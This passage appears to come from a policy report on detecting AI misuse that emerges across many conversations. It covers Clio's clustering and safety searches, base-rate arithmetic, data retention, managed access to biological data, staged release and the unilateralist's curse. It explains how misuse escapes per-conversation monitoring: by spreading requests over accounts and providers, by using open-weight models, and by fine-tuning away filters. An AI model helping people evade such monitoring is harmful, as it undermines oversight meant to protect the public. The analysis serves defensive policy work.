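Without a theorem, a developer has to look for worrying patterns in how people use its models. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) warns against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use just because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable. The paper is about harm to users, such as being drawn into narrower views, not combined know-how. But the warning applies to both, because a reviewer who sees answers one at a time can't see the sequence they form.

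Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns across conversations without having employees read them all. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

1. An AI model summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task that the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups the summaries whose numbers are similar.
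3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
4. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any group whose description still reveals private information.
5. Clio arranges the remaining groups from broad to narrow, so that an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to something much more specific.

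To test Clio, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio identified the right broad category with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test measured how well Clio sorts topics, so it is only weak evidence of how well it finds dangerous behaviour. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final group descriptions contained private information. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At the same rate, 100 million would have cost about $49,000, so money is not the main obstacle.

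Clio's minimum group size protects privacy by hiding small groups, but it would also hide someone misusing the system with a few accounts. For safety searches, Anthropic therefore turns off the size thresholds and the final privacy check, and can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised employees can see these results. When a group looks suspicious, designated staff may read the conversations in a secure environment. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically based on Clio's groups.

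Clio also helps Anthropic check its other safeguards. The researchers had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where its ratings disagreed with the company's automatic filters. The filters had flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The filters had also wrongly flagged people asking for help with job applications and *Dungeons & Dragons* players discussing how strong their monsters were.

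Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't suited to finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that something is absent. Clio can also miss dangerous combinations of knowledge, because it groups similar conversations and the pieces of a combination may look nothing alike. It is therefore better at detecting many accounts asking for the same thing than one person asking for several different things. For example, the research on fish oil and Raynaud's disease that Swanson connected belonged to separate medical literatures, so questions about the two would probably have ended up in separate groups.

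### What companies have caught

Tamkin and colleagues describe coordinated misuse that fits this pattern. Clio found many accounts requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and the company removed them. Clio also found accounts that used an identical complex prompt for sexual role-play, and several with unusual traffic that were reselling access to Claude. Simpler software that searches for matching text would have missed some of these cases.

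More recent reports cover more serious misuse. Anthropic examined 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to study the attackers' methods. It concluded that attackers were using AI in later and more complex stages of their operations. The 832 accounts didn't all belong to coordinated groups, so the figure doesn't measure how often Anthropic detects coordination.

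Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance and biological misuse. CyberScoop (2026) reports that one was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that only one case involved Anthropic's Fable- or Mythos-class models.

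That case concerned illicit distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model. Distillation is probably the clearest existing example of harmless answers adding up. One ordinary explanation of algebra barely helps a competitor, but a very large collection of good answers can transfer some of the original model's ability. Distillation is easier to detect than a combination of a few dangerous facts because it requires many requests.

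All these reports describe misuse that somebody noticed. They show that a company can connect separate accounts and act on what it finds, but they don't estimate how much it misses. They also mostly concern people who were already doing something wrong. But when an answer becomes dangerous only later, the user may have had no bad intention when asking, and the answer may have broken no rule.

### Ten harmful conversations in 100 million

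When harmful conversations are extremely rare, even an excellent detector will be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose 10 out of 100 million conversations are harmful, and a detector catches 99% of those but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 10 harmful conversations and 100,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 10,000 will be right. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, checking them all will take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of work for one person.

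A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. With the same error rates, it would reduce false alarms from 100,000 to about 100 and still keep nearly all harmful cases. In practice, the two detectors would often make the same mistakes. For example, both could flag a vaccine researcher's questions for the same reason.

Looking at related conversations together can help more. Suppose the developer knows which conversations belong together and sorts the 100 million into 10 million sets of ten, with all the harmful conversations in one set. If reviewers look only at sets with at least three flags, they will almost certainly find the harmful set and will review about one innocent set on average. This is the main statistical argument for monitoring people's behaviour over time instead of judging each conversation separately.

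The calculation wrongly assumes that false alarms occur at random. A virologist may trigger the detector every day, so there would be many more innocent sets than the example suggests. The calculation also assumes that the detector recognises each harmful conversation. If the pieces in the ten conversations all look ordinary today, the detector may flag them no more often than any others, in which case the chance that it flags even one is about 1%.

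A later discovery can make the search much easier, because reviewers can look for the fact that now matters instead of anything that might be dangerous. If 2,000 of the 100 million conversations mention that fact, a small team can read all of them in a few weeks. The developer can do this only if it still has the conversations.

### Searching old conversations after a discovery

Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic used Claude to pick out conversations about politics and voting and then ran Clio on them. It already seems technically possible for Anthropic to search in the same way for a newly important technique. But the safety searches that Tamkin and colleagues describe were prompted by events such as elections and the release of new features, not by a scientific discovery that changed the significance of old answers.

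How far back a developer can look depends on how long it keeps its data. Suppose a company has had the same number of conversations every day for five years. It can search only 1.6% of them if it deletes each one after 30 days, or 40% if it keeps them for two years. Under either policy, it would already have deleted an answer that becomes dangerous after three years.

Keeping only flagged conversations would greatly reduce the amount of data stored, and it is sensible for investigating known kinds of misuse. It helps little with answers that become dangerous later, because nobody had a reason to flag them at the time.

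Developers could also keep summaries and delete the full text. Clio's designers already prefer summaries for privacy reasons. But the person or model writing a summary has to decide what is important using the knowledge available at the time. A summary of the Columbia physicists' work in 1940 might have recorded that they measured a property of carbon but left out the result, which was what German scientists needed. A reviewer could use such a summary to find the right conversation but not to judge what the user had learned.

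A developer could also keep full conversations for longer in a few technical subjects, such as advanced virology and cryptography. If one conversation in 1,000 falls into these subjects, the developer would keep 100,000 out of 100 million. This seems the best compromise, because these conversations are the most likely to contain new and hazardous results, and the developer would still delete most people's private conversations on the normal schedule. This approach would still miss a case like Arthur Galston's thesis.

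### What one company can't see

Anthropic has agreed not to keep some customers' data. Tamkin and colleagues excluded trusted organisations with such agreements even from safety searches. Anthropic may have good reason to trust these organisations, and many have legal duties to protect information about patients or clients. But a trusted research organisation is also more likely than an ordinary user to receive a new scientific result, and if that result later became dangerous, only the organisation could find it.

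Developers know even less about how people use open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. The developer receives no record of the questions or answers unless a user shares them. A company could monitor its own service perfectly and still see only two of three answers that are dangerous together, because the third came from an open-weight model. People can also spread requests over several accounts and providers, so that no company sees all of them.

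Companies could partly close these gaps by sharing information. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside intelligence partners and public sources among the ways the company identifies worrying activity. Anthropic also shares what it learns with authorities and other companies when it considers this appropriate, and Verizon's 2026 data breach report includes some of Anthropic's results on the 832 banned accounts.

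This kind of sharing works when someone already suspects a person or group. To find harmless pieces spread across several companies, the companies would have to pool ordinary conversations from people who had done nothing suspicious. That would be far more intrusive, and companies also have commercial reasons to keep information about their users from competitors. A more reasonable approach would be to share a description of the newly dangerous fact. Each company could then search its own records and report only serious matches.

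### Objections from privacy

To detect harmless answers adding up to something dangerous, developers have to aggregate a user's questions. A year of questions to a chatbot can reveal an illness, a debt and a failing marriage, even though each question may reveal little. US Supreme Court justices Samuel Alito and Sonia Sotomayor have raised a similar concern about government surveillance. According to Just Security, a legal affairs site, both expressed support for some version of a mosaic approach, which considers how long monitoring lasts and how much it collects.

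Tamkin and colleagues reply that Clio lets a company learn about general use without employees reading millions of conversations. That is a good defence of ordinary searches, but a weaker one of safety searches, which remove some of the privacy protections and allow staff to identify accounts. A company has to justify those searches with strict limits on who can see the results and why, and outsiders have little way to check whether it follows them.

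Clio's summaries may not be completely private either. The designers could not easily apply differential privacy to detailed written summaries, so they rely on several layers of filtering and on tests of the results. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how attackers can extract private information from such summaries. Anthropic's audit of 5,000 conversations is encouraging, but it does not mathematically guarantee privacy against every later attack.

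False alarms are another problem. In the base-rate example, reviewers would read 100,000 harmless conversations to find 10 harmful ones. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically, which protects innocent people from losing access, but a stranger may still read what they wrote. Better detectors reduce both this intrusion and the work of review.

People may also want stored conversations for other purposes. Every six months, Anthropic publishes a report on government requests for data, which lets the public see some of what governments ask for. Deleting conversations protects them better, because a company can't hand over or lose what it no longer has, but it also prevents the company from checking old answers after a discovery.

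Users who distrust monitoring may also switch to unmonitored models. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some people may find a system like Clio invasive, and say that publishing how it works is part of their response. If many scientists left, the company could no longer see the conversations it had most reason to monitor.

Keeping every conversation for years is hard to justify, given the loss of privacy and the chance that a dangerous combination would still go unnoticed. Keeping a limited set of technical conversations is easier to justify if the developer tells users in advance, separates the records from its other data and lets an independent auditor check every search. Searching a patient's questions about a diagnosis would help little and could harm the patient a great deal, so the developer can reasonably delete that conversation much sooner than a laboratory's questions about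 unpublished virology.

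## What can be done if the danger is recognised only after release?

A developer that keeps technical conversations may later find that an old answer has become dangerous. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can change the model's future answers, but it has no control over what users have already copied. Similarly, readers keep their copies of a paper after a journal retracts it. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes the same point about biological data on the open web.

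Downloaded model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are a harder problem because they can produce new dangerous answers as well as preserve old ones. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), people can often remove an open model's filters, and fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further, can often undo protections added late in training.

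### When waiting is worth the cost

Because a release is permanent, a developer has reason to hold a result back and decide later, but only if it has a reasonable chance of learning something in the meantime.

Suppose a harmless result is worth 10 units to society if the developer releases it now and 9 if it waits a year. There is a 5% chance that the result is dangerous, in which case releasing it does 100 units of harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so release looks worthwhile. But if any danger is certain to become apparent within a year, the developer can wait and release the result only if it is harmless, which has an expected value of 0.95 × 9 = 8.55.

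If the developer learns nothing during the year, it will release the result anyway, with an expected value of only 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 100 = 3.55. With these invented numbers, waiting is better only if a dangerous result has more than a 19% chance of being recognised as dangerous within the year. That is a high chance for a delayed hazard, because the missing discovery may be a decade away. A wait that ends with a particular event, such as a test result or a software repair, is therefore easier to justify than an open-ended one.

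The example also assumes that waiting does little harm. It can do much more when defenders need the information, as the botulinum toxin H case showed. And if a competitor releases the same result during the wait, the developer will have delayed the benefits without preventing any harm.

### New filters and usage rules

Changing a hosted model is the quickest response. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to their models after their cryptography findings. A developer can add a filter on fairly weak evidence, because it can loosen the filter if it turns out to be too strict, as Anthropic did with its biology filters in August 2026. A new filter is most useful when few people have received the dangerous answer and few other models can give it.

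Developers can also change their usage rules. A new rule gives them clear grounds for closing an account, but an attacker will ignore it. A very specific rule could also create an attention hazard by revealing which technique developers have begun to worry about. They can avoid this by keeping the public rule general and putting the details in the filter.

Neither measure affects people who already have the answer. If the company still has the old conversations, it can search them for the answer and contact the people who received it. A research institute might agree to secure its copy, but someone planning an attack would not.

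### Managed access to a published study

In October 2025 Wittmann and co-authors published a paper in *Science* on how well DNA suppliers' screening detects proteins designed with AI, but withheld some of the data and code. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), by co-author Eric Horvitz, describes how other scientists can get them.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the withheld material and sorts it into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access must state their identity, affiliation and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms.

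The arrangement allows IBBIS to lift restrictions when the risks subside. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over. The authors also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work permanently.

This avoids one of the main problems in the toxin H case, where other laboratories depended on the discoverer's willingness to share. It also starts with the restriction, which is right if nobody is sure about the danger. But an approved researcher may still have a copy if the material later proves more dangerous than the committee thought.

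Before publication, the researchers consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations, which disagreed about how much to share. Some wanted everything public so the work could be repeated, while others worried more about misuse. Horvitz believes that no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access before.

### Restricting data before it spreads

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying managed access earlier, to the data used to train biological AI models. The proposal dates from 2025 and has five levels. The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 1 would require managed access, level 2 would add identity checks, level 3 would require approval for each use, and level 4 would require users to be screened in advance.

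At the top two levels, scientists would work in a secure computing environment. They would send their software to the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. Health researchers already analyse patient records this way, though not to train large AI models.

The rules would cover only new data. An independent board would write them and review them regularly. Scientists would be guaranteed a decision by a set deadline and would have a right of appeal. Unlike most American research rules, these would also apply to scientists without government funding.

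Bloomfield and colleagues cite evidence that leaving certain data out of training made two biological models worse at related tasks, but that further training on that data improved one of them again. AISI found that filtering data weakened the targeted abilities of open protein models and largely spared their other abilities, but that fine-tuning might undo the protection. This is a reason to control the data as well as the model, since people who can't get the data can't use it to restore an ability.

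The levels could go out of date. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that they assume a model learns abilities closely related to its training data. If future models can learn the same abilities from less sensitive data, a dataset rightly placed at level 0 in 2026 could belong at level 3 in 2030. The board could move it, but by then anyone might have a copy. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that people have repeatedly been bad at predicting what AI will be able to do.

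Restrictions could also slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But the first samples may arrive before anyone knows how serious an outbreak is, so officials would need to be able to grant the exception within days.

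NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would base access to each tool on its level of risk, and notes that managed access also allows oversight of how people use the tools. Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) says that American biological data is scattered across systems that don't work together, and proposes managed access partly as a remedy. Scientists may accept a restriction more readily if it also gives them better-organised data.

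### GPT-2 and staged release

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. In February it published a version about one-twelfth the size of the full model, followed by larger ones in May and August. In November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model gave researchers time to study how convincing its text was and how to recognise it. OpenAI built a detector that identified the full model's text about 95% of the time, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

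The delay also showed how hard it was to keep such a model private. In June a student, Connor Leahy, said he had reproduced GPT-2 and would publish his copy, but changed his mind after discussing it with OpenAI and others. In August two graduates of Brown University published their own version, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 to reproduce.

The absence of known misuse doesn't show whether the delay was necessary. People may have had little use for the model, or the early warning may have helped. A staged release is suited to finding problems that appear soon after people begin using a system. Nine months of harmless use would be weak evidence against a hazard that depends on a discovery ten years later.

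### Deadlines for software flaws

Computer security researchers have a more settled practice for dangers that someone can repair. Google's Project Zero team looks for software flaws and normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix each one. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so users have time to install the fix. The deadline puts pressure on makers that might otherwise leave a secret flaw unrepaired for years.

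Releasing a software fix can briefly increase the danger. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to find out what changed, then attack people who haven't updated.

AI strained this system in 2026. In April Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, more than 99% of which had no repair yet. The company gave selected organisations access to the model to look for flaws in their own systems. It withheld the details of unrepaired flaws but published digital fingerprints so that it could later prove what it had known. It promised to publish its report on each flaw within 135 days of telling the software's maker.

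A model can find flaws much faster than a few volunteers can repair them. Longer deadlines would give the volunteers more time, but would also give other people's models more time to find the same flaws. More help for the people writing repairs would probably do more good than changing the deadlines.

Wittmann's team borrowed this approach for biology. Microsoft Research says that the team worked confidentially with DNA suppliers and others, and published only after improved screening was in wide use. They could do this because the screening could be improved. If no countermeasure exists, the danger can be just as great when a deadline expires.

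### The unilateralist's curse

One person's restraint may not be enough. Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private, but the Brown graduates published theirs. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member effectively decides for everyone, even if all of them want what is best for society.

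Suppose five developers have the same dangerous result, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five withhold it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%. With ten developers, that chance rises to about 65%.

In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each agent's estimate of a release's value equals its true value plus a random error, and the agent goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. If the true value were −3, even five agents would have less than a 1% chance of a wrongful release, because such large errors are rare. The unilateralist's curse is therefore worst for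 releases that look debatable.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation become less willing to act alone, and suggest several ways to do this. The agents can share their evidence and reasoning, although if the information is hazardous, they may disagree about whether to share it. An agent who can't consult the others can ask what the release is probably worth, given that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act if they estimate the value of acting to be above zero, but this threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four.

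Agents can also keep their own opinions but let a law, an institution or a majority vote decide what they do. If no vote is possible, they can try to predict how one would turn out. In the example with five developers, a majority vote would reduce the chance of a wrongful release from 41% to about 0.9%, because at least three of them would have to make the same mistake. American microbiologists similarly agreed in 1974 to pause certain genetic engineering experiments until a conference could discuss the risks. The pause lasted until scientists agreed on guidelines at Asilomar in February 1975.

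These figures depend on the developers' errors being independent. Real developers read the same papers and use similar tests, so they may all overlook the same future discovery. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance of release would be 10% with or without a vote. For delayed hazards, adding a specialist from another field would therefore probably help more than adding another AI company.

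Giving every developer a veto would block harmless results too often. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless result dangerous, at least one would block it about 41% of the time.

Another objection, which Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, is that mavericks who defied their contemporaries have often brought about progress. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. They reply that mavericks' successes may be easier to remember than their failures, and that a fair vote might include people who could not have acted themselves.

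*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ideas already discourage people from acting alone. It says anyone who opposes an action should point to specific harms. That is a fair demand in most of science, where a general rule of deferring to others could block almost anything. A commenter replied that acting alone may be good "until it suddenly isn't", because new technologies can do more lasting harm.

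A developer has the strongest reason to defer to other developers when a release is irreversible and some of them can name a plausible danger. Even if it disagrees, it loses little by letting outside experts examine the result first. A vote is unlikely to reveal a danger if nobody can already name one.

### Building defences before a capability spreads

Restrictions mainly buy time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argued that society should use that time to prepare. She was responding to proposals to keep dangerous AI from malicious people indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards to models.

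Toner argues mainly that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while reaching any fixed level of ability gets rapidly cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing centre may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. Officials could watch a few huge centres, but to keep a fixed ability out of reach they would eventually have to watch almost everyone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that even nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy, although officials could focus on one physical bottleneck, enriched uranium.

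Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to help power and water companies improve their computer security, screen purchases of synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner isn't a specialist in these fields and offers the list only as a sketch. She also supports better forecasts of which capabilities are coming and limited delays, such as keeping the newest models private for a time.

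*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that limiting the spread of AI blocks beneficial uses and becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for biology, with chapters on preventing attacks and on detecting, tracing and recovering from them.

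The argument for longer restriction starts from premises that Toner accepts: some people will attempt attacks, society isn't ready to stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions. Defences may also take longer to build than the buffer lasts.

Late recognition leaves less time to build defences. Suppose a capability spreads widely 24 months after it first appears, and the necessary defences take 18 months to build. If people recognise the danger at once, the defences will be ready six months early. If they recognise it after 15 months, the defences will be nine months late. Delaying the spread by six months would still leave them three months late.

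Toner warns that there may also be no buffer, because new techniques could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She doubts her approach would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several threats arrived within a few years.

Toner has found that many advocates of restriction actually want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders a head start, which she also supports, so the two sides may be closer than they seem. They still disagree about restrictions meant to last. A short delay is often enough for a software flaw, but a longer one is easier to defend for knowledge that could help cause a pandemic, especially while few groups have that knowledge.

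Broad defences have another advantage against delayed hazards, because people can build them without knowing which information will become dangerous. For example, better disease monitoring would help against an engineered virus even if every reviewer had missed the danger in the paper used to make it.

### Whom to tell first

A developer that recognises a danger late also has to decide whom to tell. Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing hazardous information in whatever way most disadvantages likely misusers relative to people who would use it well. The best choice may lie between publishing everything and saying nothing, such as verifying who receives the information or publishing a finding without pointing out how someone could misuse it.

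Lewis and colleagues also mention specialist language as a possible barrier, but it is probably weak now that chatbots can explain technical papers to almost anyone.

Sometimes any choice increases one threat while reducing another. For H5N1, Lewis and colleagues treat nature as one of the "bad actors", because withholding research details could make the natural virus harder to monitor.

If an old answer has become dangerous but few people have noticed, a public warning could lead attackers to it. The developer should usually first tell those who can reduce the danger, such as a software maker or a health agency, and give them enough detail to act. If outsiders doubt the danger, a zero-knowledge proof can sometimes provide evidence without revealing the method.

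A public warning makes more sense once attackers are already using the information, because silence then mainly keeps defenders uninformed. It also makes sense when the defence depends on many people. A software maker can write a patch in private, but millions of users have to install it, and they need to know it is urgent.
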